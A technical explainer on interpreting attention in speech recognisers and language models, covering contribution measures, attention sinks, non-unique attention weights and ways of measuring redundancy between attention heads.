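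This is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness, because the standard is what people consider a correct alignment. The result also depended on which English word they matched. Picking the layer with the longest contributions gave the 25.0% error rate when they looked for the source of the word the decoder had just received as input, but 83.0% when they looked for the source of the word it was about to output.

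A long vector may also have little effect on the model's predictions. Liu, Joshi and colleagues used the length of a head's output to find heads that respond to story-like text (*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, 2026). They removed these heads and checked whether predictions worsened more for more story-like texts. The correlation was −0.01 in GPT-2, 0.13 in Gemma and 0.27 in Llama, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for neurons selected by the same correlation rule. The GPT-2 result is based on only two heads.

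### Vectors that cancel

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show when two contributions oppose each other. Suppose that two heads both give frame $j$ a weight of 0.5, and that its projected value vectors are $(1, 2)$ in one head and $(-1, -2)$ in the other. The layer adds

$$0.5\,(1, 2) + 0.5\,(-1, -2) = (0, 0)$$

so frame $j$ contributes nothing, although an attention map averaged over the two heads shows a weight of 0.5. Measuring each head separately doesn't reveal the cancellation either, since each contribution has a length of about 1.12. The norm-based measure for a whole layer avoids this error by adding the vectors before taking the length.

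It can still miss cancellation between different frames. *Contribution Weights* therefore measures how far each weighted vector points in the direction of the layer's output:

$$c_{ij}^{h} = \alpha_{ij}^{h} \cdot \frac{\|u_j^{h}\|}{\|o_i\|} \cdot \cos(o_i, u_j^{h})$$

The cosine is 1 when the projected value vector points in the same direction as the output, 0 when the two are perpendicular, and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart. The contribution weights sum to 1 over all heads and positions. The table applies the formula to the three-frame head whose context vector was $(0.845, 0.579)$, leaving out the output projection.

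| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Value vector | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Length of weighted value vector | 0.665 | 0.489 | 0.201 |
| Contribution weight | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Frame 3 has 9% of the attention but supplies 19% of the output, because its value vector is long and points in roughly the same direction as the output.

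Contribution weights are harder to interpret when value vectors point in opposing directions. If a head gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to the value vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, its output is $(0.2, 0)$ and the contribution weights are 3 and −2. Although these add up to one, they can't be read as shares of responsibility.

In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contribution weights. The first token accounts for much of the mismatch, and excluding it raised the figure to 45%. Multiplying the attention weight by the relative length of the value vector then raised it to 58%, while multiplying by the cosine instead raised it to 83%, so direction mattered more than length in this model. The evidence that contribution weights are faithful comes from the deletion test described earlier, not from these percentages, because a contribution weight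 is by definition the product of these three factors. All of these tests used text models that predict the next token.

### Many sets of weights, one output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that different attention weights can give exactly the same head output when the input is long enough. Take one row of weights $a = (a_1, \dots, a_T)$ and stack the head's value vectors into a matrix $V$ with $T$ rows and 64 columns. The context vector is $aV$. Now add a change $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T)$ to the weights. The new row is still a valid set of weights with the same output if it meets three conditions:

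$$\delta V = 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{T} \delta_j = 0, \qquad a_j + \delta_j \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } j$$

The first condition, that the context vector stays the same, gives 64 equations, one for each component. The second, that the weights still sum to one, gives one more. With $T$ unknowns and at most 65 independent equations, at least $T - 65$ independent changes to the weights satisfy both conditions. The third condition, that no weight is negative, only limits the size of these changes. Softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions leaves none negative.

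For example, if three frames have one-component values of 1, 2 and 3 and weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the output is 2. Adding $(0.2, -0.4, 0.2)$ to the weights changes them to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle frame now has the smallest weight instead of the largest, but the output is still 2.

Whisper's value vectors have 64 components and its encoder has 1,500 frames, so each row of encoder weights can change in at least 1,435 independent directions without changing the head's output. The same is true of each row of cross-attention over the audio. Many other changes probably leave the output nearly the same, because neighbouring frames tend to have similar value vectors. But the number of directions doesn't measure how far the weights can move. When a head puts almost all its weight on one frame, the other weights are already close to zero and can hardly fall, so the alternatives may all look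 much like the original.

The adversarial weights in text models only had to keep the final prediction about the same, whereas here the head's output is identical, and so is everything the model computes from it. The original weights are still correct, since the head used them to compute its output, but some features of the map, including its highest peak, may have no effect on that output.

Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of a row of weights that has no effect on the head's output. It does this by subtracting the row's projection onto the changes $\delta$ that satisfy $\delta V = 0$. In BERT, whose heads also use 64 components, effective and raw attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and increasingly different for longer ones. The peak on the separator disappeared in the middle layers, which agrees with the finding that the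 separator's value vectors are short. Kobayashi and colleagues object that effective attention only separates weights that cancel from weights that don't, and doesn't account for the length of the value vectors. Their own measure also works on short inputs, where effective attention is identical to raw attention.

Some effective attention weights can be negative. Brunner and colleagues considered a version whose weights also sum to one, but found it unclear how to interpret. Naim and Asher later adopted this constraint for their efficient attention, whose weights can still be negative. They report that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial weights reduce to the same efficient attention as the original weights, up to rounding, a result their theory doesn't guarantee.

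The non-uniqueness result is also limited, because its proof allows any positive weights that add up to one, while a model can only use weights that its queries and keys produce. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) accounts for this by calling a head's weights unidentifiable only if the query-key step could also have produced alternative weights.

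Requiring that the model be able to compute the alternative weights itself is much stricter. If the keys stay fixed, a head can change one row of weights only by changing its query. A query in Whisper has 64 components, and keeping the output the same imposes 64 equations, so comparing the number of unknowns with the number of equations no longer guarantees that an alternative exists. The 1,435 directions therefore describe weights that a researcher could insert by hand, but the model may be unable to compute any of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar objection to Jain and Wallace's inserted weights.

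### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of the attention weight from many other positions, whatever its content. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the usual explanation is that softmax forces each row of weights to add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no position is relevant. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes how language models put this surplus weight on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so the large weight adds almost nothing to the output.

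In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token gives all its attention to itself. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tested whether this is why the first token becomes the sink. Forcing token 16 in Llama-2-7B to do the same raised its sink score, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.009 to 0.925 at the loosest threshold for calling a token a sink. At the strictest threshold, the score reached only 0.0095, so the intervention created a weaker sink than the natural one.

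Sinks don't always depend on position. In the translation model NLLB-200, *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found them on language tags and punctuation marks. An analyst can filter out these tokens by type before reading the attention map, but this wouldn't work for audio frames, which have no fixed vocabulary.

An attention sink can have a large weight but contribute little to a head's output if its value vector is short. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate the output at many positions.

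Even a short value vector can matter. *Contribution Weights* found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's projected value vectors tend to point away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' vectors have an average cosine of about 0.2 with each other. Gradually shrinking the first token's value vector to zero made the model steadily worse at predicting text. The paper suggests that the first token, which acts as an attention sink, cancels the combined effect of many small, unwanted weights.

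A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that the other tokens' values average $(1, 0)$ and the sink's value is $(-0.2, 0)$. With a weight of $\alpha$ on the sink, the first component of the output is

$$(1 - \alpha) - 0.2\,\alpha = 1 - 1.2\,\alpha$$

The output is zero when the sink has five sixths of the weight, but the output's length is 0.2 again when the sink has all of it. A higher weight on the sink therefore doesn't always mean a smaller output.

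### Sinks in speech models

The direct evidence for speech comes mainly from systems that contain a language model. Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues studied one of these, Llama-AVSR, in *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025). This recogniser passes the output of Whisper's encoder, a lip-reading encoder, or both to a Llama language model. They found attention sinks at the first token, at markers around the audio and video, and at words in the instruction. The sink at the first token was already present in the original language model, and the others appeared during fine-tuning for speech.

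These later sinks had hidden states that pointed in nearly the same direction as the first token's. Anand and colleagues rotated the hidden states to test whether this alignment caused the sinks. Rotating a sink's hidden state towards that of an ordinary token removed the sink, and rotating an ordinary token's hidden state towards that of the first token created a new sink.

Fine-tuning the recogniser with a penalty on similarity between the first token and all the others removed the attention sinks at later tokens. For audio alone, the benefit depended on how many neighbouring encoder vectors the system averaged into one before the language model.

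| Encoder vectors averaged into one | WER without the penalty | WER with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.62% | 2.61% |
| 16 | 4.83% | 3.91% |
| 32 | 12.92% | 11.50% |

Anand and colleagues conclude that the later sinks harm recognition when audio positions are scarce. But the penalty changes every token's hidden state, so the improvement may have other causes. They also chose the strength of the penalty based on its results. They didn't report the lengths of the value vectors, so although the experiment shows that speech recognisers of this type have sinks, it doesn't show how much those sinks contribute.

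*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) examines value vectors in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video, audio and text. The sink's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens, as in text models. If these vectors contributed nothing, heads that put most of their weight on the sink should be safe to remove. Yoo and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured accuracy on questions about what can be seen and heard in videos. Removing one head with a sink score of 0.76 raised overall accuracy by 1.36 points, but removing another with a score of 0.78 lowered it by 3.91 points.

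A high weight on the sink therefore doesn't show that a head is dispensable. Removing a head also removes whatever it collects from other tokens, so the sink's value vector may not have caused the loss. In a separate test, Yoo and colleagues set the largest component of the sink's key to zero. This sent the attention elsewhere, and accuracy on one video benchmark fell from 54.1% to 48.6%. So the model needs the sink, or at least performs worse when its attention is suddenly redirected.

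High attention to audio can also be informative. Park and colleagues added up the attention that each audio position receives from other audio positions, across all layers and heads of a language model. They trained a linear model to predict this total from the speech encoder's output. In the speech model Voxtral, deleting the 10% of positions with the highest predicted attention raised WER by 53 percentage points more than deleting equally loud positions. The predictions remained as accurate when the researchers left out the attention sink.

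This deletion test used predicted attention, and attention summed over all layers and heads may be more reliable than a single map. The result is still evidence against dismissing large weights in general. An analyst has to separate sinks from positions that supply information, which requires the value vectors or an intervention. None of these studies measured value vectors inside a speech encoder. Whisper's silent padding would be an obvious place to look for sinks in such an encoder.

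### Information that bypasses attention

The layer adds the attention output $o_i$ to the old vector $x_i$ through a residual connection. If $o_i$ is short compared with $x_i$, the attention weights have little effect on the new vector, however they are distributed.

Alastruey, Ferrando and colleagues (2022), in *On the Locality of Attention in Direct Speech Translation*, measured this in encoders for speech recognition and speech translation. They used a later version of the norm-based measure that includes the residual connection:

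$$C_{ij} = \begin{cases} \Big\| \sum_{h} \alpha_{ij}^{h}\, u_j^{h} \Big\| & \text{if } j \ne i \\[1ex] \Big\| x_i + \sum_{h} \alpha_{ii}^{h}\, u_i^{h} \Big\| & \text{if } j = i \end{cases}$$

In the translation encoder, each position's own contribution made up about 65% of the total, even though an input averaged 166 positions. Most of the rest came from nearby positions, except in the first three layers. Alastruey and colleagues then trained translation models in which the other nine layers could attend only to a window of 5 to 25 positions. These models' BLEU scores were within 0.04 points of the original models' scores in all three languages. Models can therefore learn to translate about as well without distant attention weights in those nine layers, though the original models may still have used them.

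The feed-forward network can amplify or suppress what attention has added, and the attention weights don't reflect this. It can also influence attention in later layers. In Llama-AVSR, the attention sinks have a few hidden-state components at least a thousand times larger than the median, which Anand and colleagues traced to the feed-forward network in the language model's second layer. Value Zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues used to study French homophones, accounts for the feed-forward network by comparing the outputs of the whole layer.

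## How alike are the attention heads of a trained speech recogniser?

Two heads with similar attention weights can still produce different outputs, because each multiplies its weights by its own value vectors. In the Conformer that Audhkhasi and colleagues analysed in 2022, the heads' weights were far more alike than their value vectors, with a typical pair scoring about 0.65 for weights and 0.09 for values on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The researchers concluded that the heads often focus on the same frames. The gap is hard to interpret, though, because unrelated heads can score high for weights and identical heads can score low for values.

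### The Conformer measurement

The model had 17 Conformer layers with 8 heads each and 118 million parameters. Audhkhasi and colleagues trained it to convergence on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, and every frame could attend to the whole utterance. The model's WER was 2.0% on the easier development set and 5.1% on the harder one. It had no relative position encoding, a component that makes attention scores depend on the distance between two frames. A second Conformer with this component reached 1.9% and 4.3%, but the researchers report only its WER, not how alike its heads were.

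To compare heads $m$ and $n$, they took the cosine between the two heads' vectors at each frame and averaged it over all $T$ frames:

$$d(m,n) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{r_t^{m} \cdot r_t^{n}}{\|r_t^{m}\|\,\|r_t^{n}\|}$$

Here $r_t^m$ is whatever one wants to compare at frame $t$. It can be head $m$'s row of $T$ attention weights, or its query, key, value or context vector, each of which has 64 components. The diversity loss of a layer with $N$ heads then squares these averages and adds them up over all pairs of different heads:

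$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{m \ne n} d(m,n)^2$$

Despite the name, a high diversity loss means that the heads are alike. (It is called a loss because the researchers also used it as a penalty in training.)

Audhkhasi and colleagues report the loss summed over all 17 layers, which is hard to interpret without knowing the maximum. Eight heads form 56 ordered pairs, so a layer of identical heads would have the maximum loss of 56/64, and 17 such layers would total 14.9. Dividing each reported sum by 14.9 and taking the square root gives the root-mean-square cosine between two heads. The right-hand column lists these converted values, which aren't in the paper.

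| What the cosine compares | Diversity loss, summed over 17 layers (easier development set) | Root-mean-square cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 6.37 | 0.65 |
| Keys | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Queries | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Context vectors | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Value vectors | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The other three LibriSpeech evaluation sets gave nearly the same results, with sums of 6.02 to 6.31 for weights and 0.13 or 0.14 for values. Squaring the cosines exaggerates the gap between weights and values. The loss is 49 times as high for weights, but the typical cosine is only 7 times as high.

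The similarity also varied between layers. Audhkhasi and colleagues plotted the cosines between the heads' attention weights in every second layer for one utterance, and all pairs in the last layer were extremely similar. But this layer can't account for the whole result. Even if every pair in it had a cosine of 1, the root-mean-square cosine in the other 16 layers would still have to be 0.63 to give the reported sum.

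The paper doesn't compare any of these scores with those expected for unrelated heads. The chance levels, the rotation argument and the merged-head derivation below are independent calculations based on the paper's definitions, made without access to the trained model.

### Unrelated attention weights already look alike

Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine between two rows of weights can't be negative either, and it's often high even when the heads favour different frames. Suppose one head spreads its weights over four frames as $(0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$ and another as $(0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4)$. The first head favours the first frame and the second favours the last, yet their cosine is $0.24/0.28 = 0.86$.

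For long rows of independent weights, the expected cosine depends only on how unevenly each head distributes its weight. Let $c_v$ be the standard deviation of a row's weights divided by their mean. If it is the same for both heads, their cosine will be close to

$$b = \frac{1}{1 + c_v^2}$$

If the weights follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, then $c_v = 1$ and the cosine is about 0.5. An encoder made up entirely of such heads would have a summed diversity loss of about 3.7, more than half of what Audhkhasi and colleagues measured, even though its heads would be unrelated.

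The chance level $b$ is the fraction of frames that a head effectively uses. The effective number of frames is commonly measured as $1/\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2$, which equals $k$ when a head gives equal weight to $k$ frames and none to the rest. Dividing this by the total number of frames gives $b$. Two unrelated heads that each effectively use half the frames will therefore have a cosine of about 0.5, and two that each concentrate on a random 5% of the frames will have a cosine of about 0.05.

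Audhkhasi and colleagues call their measure a correlation coefficient, but an ordinary (Pearson) correlation first subtracts the mean, which brings unrelated heads down to zero. In the four-frame example, the correlation is −0.33. For two equally spread rows with cosine $c$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{c - b}{1 - b}$$

The paper doesn't report how widely the heads spread their weights, so $b$ is unknown. The table gives the correlation corresponding to a cosine of 0.65 at several values of $b$.

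| Effective share of frames that each head uses ($b$) | Correlation when the cosine is 0.65 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.63 |
| 25% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.30 |
| 65% | 0 |

Audhkhasi and colleagues are right that the heads often attended to the same frames if those heads were sharply focused, but diffuse heads with little or nothing in common could produce the same similarity score. A cosine near 1 in the last layer is also ambiguous, because the heads could be picking out the same few frames or all taking something close to a plain average of the utterance.

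The attention formula printed in the paper is a small reason to suspect diffuse weights. It divides the query-key products by 64, the number of components, instead of by 8, the square root of 64. If the components of queries and keys are independent with a variance of one, dividing by 8 gives scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the attention weights of unrelated heads then have a cosine of about 0.37. Dividing by 64 gives a standard deviation of 1/8 and a cosine of about 0.98. However, training can compensate by producing longer queries and keys, and the formula may be a misprint.

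Other measures of similarity between attention weights also have a chance level. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) compared attention weights across the layers of a 24-layer BERT and a 12-layer image model, using a score based on total variation distance. It matched each head with the most similar head in another layer. Adjacent layers were especially similar, and the paper concludes that at least one head is redundant wherever two layers match this well. But the total variation distance between two unrelated rows of exponentially distributed weights is only about 0.5, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Choosing the best match from a whole layer also raises the similarity score.

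### Identical value vectors can look unrelated

The low score for value vectors is even weaker evidence, because a head's value vectors have no fixed coordinates. Take any rotation $R$ of the 64-dimensional space in which a head's value vectors lie. Rotate all of them, and put the reverse rotation $R^\top$ into the head's block of the output projection:

$$\alpha_{ij}\,(v_j R)(R^\top W_O) = \alpha_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

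The head adds exactly the same vector to the layer's output as before, so the model's transcripts stay the same, even though the cosine between this head's value vectors and another head's has changed.

For example, suppose two heads have identical value vectors, so their cosine is 1. In one head, we group the 64 components into 32 pairs and rotate each pair by a quarter turn, replacing $(a, b)$ with $(-b, a)$. Each pair now contributes $a \cdot (-b) + b \cdot a = 0$ to the dot product, so the cosine between the two heads is 0 at every frame. If we adjust the output projection to undo the rotation, the model computes exactly what it did before. The diversity loss for value vectors can therefore take its highest or its lowest value for two heads that do the same thing. The same is true for context vectors, which rotate with the value vectors.

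A trained model's coordinates start from a random initialisation, and its training objective doesn't reward two heads for using the same ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that the cosine between two random vectors with $d$ components approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. For 64 components, the standard deviation is 0.125. The cosines of 0.09 for the value vectors and 0.11 for the context vectors are both smaller, so arbitrary coordinates could produce them whether or not the heads extract the same information.

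The score expected by chance depends on how much the value vectors vary between frames, because $d(m,n)$ averages the cosine over frames before squaring it. If a head's value vectors point in much the same direction at every frame, the average is about as large as a single cosine, and 0.125 is the right comparison. If they vary from frame to frame, positive and negative cosines partly cancel, so chance alone would give a lower score and 0.09 could reflect some real agreement between the heads. A score of 0.09 isn't evidence that the heads' values differ in either case.

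Queries and keys also have arbitrary coordinates, since rotating both by the same $R$ leaves their dot products unchanged. But their scores of 0.19 and 0.20 are clearly above 0.125. Random coordinates would rarely produce such a gap across 17 layers, so the heads' queries and keys probably share some directions.

Attention weights don't have this problem, because the components of a row of weights are frames, and no rotation inside a head can turn frame 10 into frame 50. The 6.37 for weights comes from a score that starts too high, and the 0.13 for values depends on an arbitrary choice, so comparing them doesn't establish that the Conformer's heads collect different information from the same frames, although they may well do so.

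### Two heads with the same weights

Suppose that two heads really do have identical attention weights. Stack a layer's input vectors into a matrix $X$ with one row per frame, and let $A$ be the matrix of attention weights that both heads share. Together the two heads add

$$A X W_V^1 W_O^1 + A X W_V^2 W_O^2 = A X \left(W_V^1 W_O^1 + W_V^2 W_O^2\right)$$

So the two heads are equivalent to one head with the weights $A$ and a larger value map, the matrix in brackets. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can pass on. Each of the two products has a rank of at most 64, because it maps the input through 64 components. Their sum can have a rank of up to 128, twice the maximum for a single ordinary head.

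For instance, suppose two heads have the same attention weights, but one copies information about low frequencies from each frame and the other copies information about high frequencies. The heads then average different frequencies over the same stretch of sound. Their weights have a cosine similarity of 1, but removing either head would lose half of the information.

The second set of queries and keys is redundant in this case. With 512-dimensional inputs and 64-dimensional heads, two separate heads need eight matrices of 32,768 numbers each. The merged head needs the equivalent of six, because its value matrix and its block of the output projection are both twice as large. Merging therefore saves a quarter of the parameters and avoids computing one attention matrix. If all eight heads in a layer had the same attention weights, the merged value map could have a rank of up to 512, the most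 that 512-dimensional vectors allow. The layer could no longer draw on different frames for different purposes, which was the reason for having several heads, but it would keep its full capacity to transform what it collects.

The second head is redundant in a stronger sense if the combined map has a rank of 64 or less, because one ordinary head could then replace the pair. The rank is this low when both value matrices read the same 64 directions of the input, or when both heads write to the same 64 directions.

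Trained speech models contain an extreme case of shared attention weights. *Stochastic Attention Head Removal* (2020) reports that some heads in trained Transformer recognisers have attention matrices close to the identity matrix, so each frame attends almost only to itself. Any two such heads have a cosine near 1. They do no context mixing, and by the same derivation all of them in a layer amount to a single linear map applied to each frame separately. The paper treats such heads as not useful, though the linear map may still have a function.

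In the text model GPT2-small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that a head with this kind of attention pattern acts as a hub. Its value matrix reads directions that many earlier heads write to, and it writes to directions that many later heads use to compute their keys. The evidence comes from comparing weight matrices, not from removing the head. Yamagiwa and colleagues also note that the residual connection can carry information past the head.

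The derivation applies exactly only when the weights are identical, and a cosine of 0.65 is far from that. For two rows of equal length, the difference between them has a relative length of

$$\sqrt{2(1 - 0.65)} = 0.84$$

Swapping one row for the other would thus change the weights by 84% of the row's length. How much the head's output would change again depends on the value vectors. Determining how many of the Conformer's heads are functionally redundant therefore requires an experiment that removes or merges heads, because the similarity score and the algebra are not enough.

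### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) can compare two heads' value vectors without relying on their coordinates. For each head, it measures how similar every frame's vector is to every other frame's, then checks whether the two heads have the same pattern of similarities. Rotating a head's vectors doesn't change the dot products between them, so it doesn't change the pattern.

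Let $V_m$ and $V_n$ be the heads' value vectors, stacked with one row per frame and with the average over frames subtracted. The linear version of CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(m,n) = \frac{\|V_m^\top V_n\|_F^2}{\|V_m^\top V_m\|_F\ \|V_n^\top V_n\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. For the two identical heads in the quarter-turn example, CKA is 1 before and after the rotation, while the cosine falls from 1 to 0.

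Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, used CKA on a language model with a different kind of attention. Each head in a Differential Transformer computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other, scaled by a learned number $\lambda$:

$$\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_1 K_1^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) - \lambda\, \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_2 K_2^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)\right) V$$

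The Differential Transformer subtracts one set of attention weights from another to cancel the attention that both give to irrelevant words. The original model wasn't public, so Kong and colleagues trained their own version with 0.4 billion parameters on about 30 billion tokens of text. They measured how alike the heads were within this model and within a standard Transformer, using the cosine distance between the heads' attention weights and CKA between the features that the heads extract with their value matrices. The Differential Transformer's heads were less alike on both measures. It also has fewer and wider heads than a standard model, so they checked whether this explained the difference by training a standard model with half as many heads, each twice as wide. Its heads' attention weights were about as similar as those of the first standard model, which suggests that the subtraction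 was responsible.

The CKA result is better evidence than the cosine result that the heads extract different features, because it doesn't depend on the sign of the weights. Subtracting one set of weights from another produces negative weights, so the cosine between unrelated heads is no longer forced to be high, and this lower chance level may account for part of the greater cosine distance. Kong and colleagues present both results as plots without summary statistics, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

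Two sets of unrelated random vectors with 64 components have a CKA of about $64/(T + 64)$ over $T$ frames, or 0.11 for 500 frames. Heads in the same layer would probably score higher even with random value matrices, because they all receive the same input, and frames with nearly the same input vector have similar value vectors in every head. A high CKA therefore needs a comparison with untrained heads before it can count as redundancy.

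Another weakness is that CKA ignores rotations but not stretching. Kong and colleagues also developed a method called DEX, which adapts an existing language model by subtracting from some heads' outputs a learned linear function of those same outputs. They found lower CKA between the heads afterwards and took this as a sign of greater functional diversity. But if $O$ is a head's output and $W_D$ is the learned matrix, the next step computes

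$$O\,(I - \lambda W_D)\,W_O$$

and an ordinary head could do the same with a different output projection. A change that the output projection could absorb may thus lower CKA by itself. DEX also retrains the key, value and output matrices, so the heads may have become more diverse for other reasons.

### The projection kernel

The projection kernel, which Yamagiwa and colleagues applied to attention heads in 2026, ignores stretching as well. It compares the heads' weight matrices directly and needs no input. A value matrix turns a model's long input vector into a shorter one, 64 components in GPT2-small, and so it reads only a 64-dimensional subspace of the input. No invertible change of the head's own coordinates affects which subspace that is. The projection kernel measures the overlap between two such subspaces $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{S}'$:

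$$\text{PK}(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{S}') = \|U^\top U'\|_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of $U'$ do the same for the other. The first of the angles $\theta_i$ is between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The second is between the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on. The score is 64 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. If they share exactly ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 10.

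Yamagiwa and colleagues worked out the chance level, which averages $m^2/d$ for random $m$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space. In their analogy, if one person puts red balls into 64 of 768 boxes at random and another independently does the same with blue balls, about $64^2/768 = 5.3$ boxes will contain both colours. For random subspaces with these dimensions, which are those of GPT2-small, the standard deviation is only about 0.11, so even a modest excess over 5.3 stands out.

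The score averaged 7.65 over all pairs of heads in GPT2-small, for queries, keys, values and outputs together. That is above chance but well below 64, so most pairs of heads use largely different subspaces. Heads in the same layer mostly overlapped more than this average, and their overlap increased with depth for queries and keys but decreased for values and outputs. Heads in later layers therefore share more of the directions they use to compute their attention weights, but read and write more distinct content. This resembles the pattern that Audhkhasi and colleagues reported for the Conformer, and here it can't be a product of the heads' coordinates. It isn't the same finding, though, because two heads can use the same query and key subspaces and still compute different attention weights.

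Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested whether overlap is related to function. Earlier researchers had identified what certain heads in GPT2-small do when the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. A pair of heads with the same role had a higher projection kernel than a pair with no shared role about 81% of the time. The clearest case was induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Ranking all 10,296 pairs of heads by the overlap of their keys put the 15 induction pairs near the top, with an average precision of about 0.69 (a random order would give about 0.001). Ranking them by the overlap of their values gave only 0.009. Heads that do the same job can therefore have similar keys and quite different values. However, researchers identify induction heads mainly by where they attend, which biases this comparison towards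 keys.

The projection kernel uses only the weight matrices, so it gives every direction the same importance, including directions in which the model's actual inputs hardly vary. It can also be 64 for two heads that read the same subspace but use it differently. CKA reflects real inputs, but only those in the sample. Using CKA on the weight matrices doesn't combine the advantages of the two measures. Yamagiwa and colleagues tried this as a baseline, but their version matches the heads' components one by one, so it again depends on coordinates. It averaged 0.81 over all pairs and barely distinguished most of them.

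Both studies used text models with fewer than a billion parameters for these comparisons. For the Conformer's 512-dimensional vectors, the projection kernel between unrelated value matrices would average $64^2/512 = 8$, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. A score well above 8 would mean that the heads use overlapping parts of the input despite their low cosine similarity. Anyone with the trained model could check this without running audio through it.

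## When does head redundancy arise in training, and can it be prevented?

No study seems to have shown when the attention heads of a speech recogniser become alike. Audhkhasi and colleagues write that the Conformer's heads become highly correlated during training, but they measured only the finished model. Researchers who followed the heads of text models through training reached different answers depending on what they measured. Two training methods, penalising similarity between heads and removing heads at random, have modestly lowered the WER of speech recognisers. However, random removal made the heads of a speech encoder more alike.

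### The missing starting point

The Conformer's diversity loss for attention weights was 6.37 at the end of training, whereas identical heads would score 14.9. We can't tell from the final value alone whether the loss rose or fell during training, because an untrained model can start with a surprisingly high loss.

The paper doesn't report the loss before training, but the chance levels for heads with random queries and keys give a rough estimate. An untrained encoder would have a loss of about 2.0 if the model divides the query-key products by 8, and about 14.4 if it divides them by 64, as in the printed formula. Training would have made the heads more alike in the first case and less alike in the second. Measuring the loss of one untrained copy of the model would show which case is correct.

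Recent studies of speech models have saved the necessary checkpoints but used them for another purpose. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) trained wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, a similar encoder that learns from automatically generated labels, and saved about 380 checkpoints over 200,000 training steps, including one at each of the first 100 steps. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) covers the same two designs from step 100 to step 650,000. Both studies train small classifiers, called probes, to test when linguistic structure can be read from a model's internal vectors. A layer's output mixes the contributions of all its heads, so probing it doesn't reveal whether the heads are alike. But computing the diversity loss requires only a saved model and some audio, so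 checkpoints like these could supply the missing curve of diversity loss over training.

### Heads of text models over time

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tracked how much a German-to-English translation model depended on each of its heads. The model had 6 layers with 8 heads per layer. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they ranked the heads by how much a small change in each head's contribution changed the model's error. They then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important.

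When Michel and colleagues removed heads after the first two epochs, translation quality fell in proportion to the number removed. This suggests that the heads were about equally important, though the ranking used to choose which heads to remove may have been less accurate so early in training. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the original BLEU score. Dispensable heads therefore appeared early in training, but not at the very start. These heads may have resembled others or done nothing useful, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Whisper has the same encoder-decoder design, so a similar course is plausible there but not established.

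Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Learning to Forget Attention*, use "redundancy" in a different sense. They train a linear probe to predict the output $a$ of an attention layer at one position from the vector that the position had before attention. If $\hat a$ is the prediction, the redundancy is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\|a - \hat a\|}{\|a\|}$$

In a small GPT-2 trained from scratch, $R$ rose from 0.52 at 10,000 steps to 0.67 at 50,000, 0.71 at 100,000 and 0.72 at 300,000. Attention therefore became more predictable as the model improved, mostly in the first third of training.

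This measure compares attention with what a position already contains, not heads with each other. A head that attends only to its own position scores close to 1, because its output is a linear function of that position's vector. The nearly diagonal heads in trained speech recognisers would therefore count as highly redundant even if each did something different. A high $R$ would also be hard to interpret in a speech encoder. Neighbouring frames are so similar that a head could collect useful context from them and still be predictable. Shihab and colleagues' headline figure, that 88% of attention operations are predictable, is the average $R$ of two released GPT-2 models. It describes the size of the probe's error, not the share of operations that are predictable.

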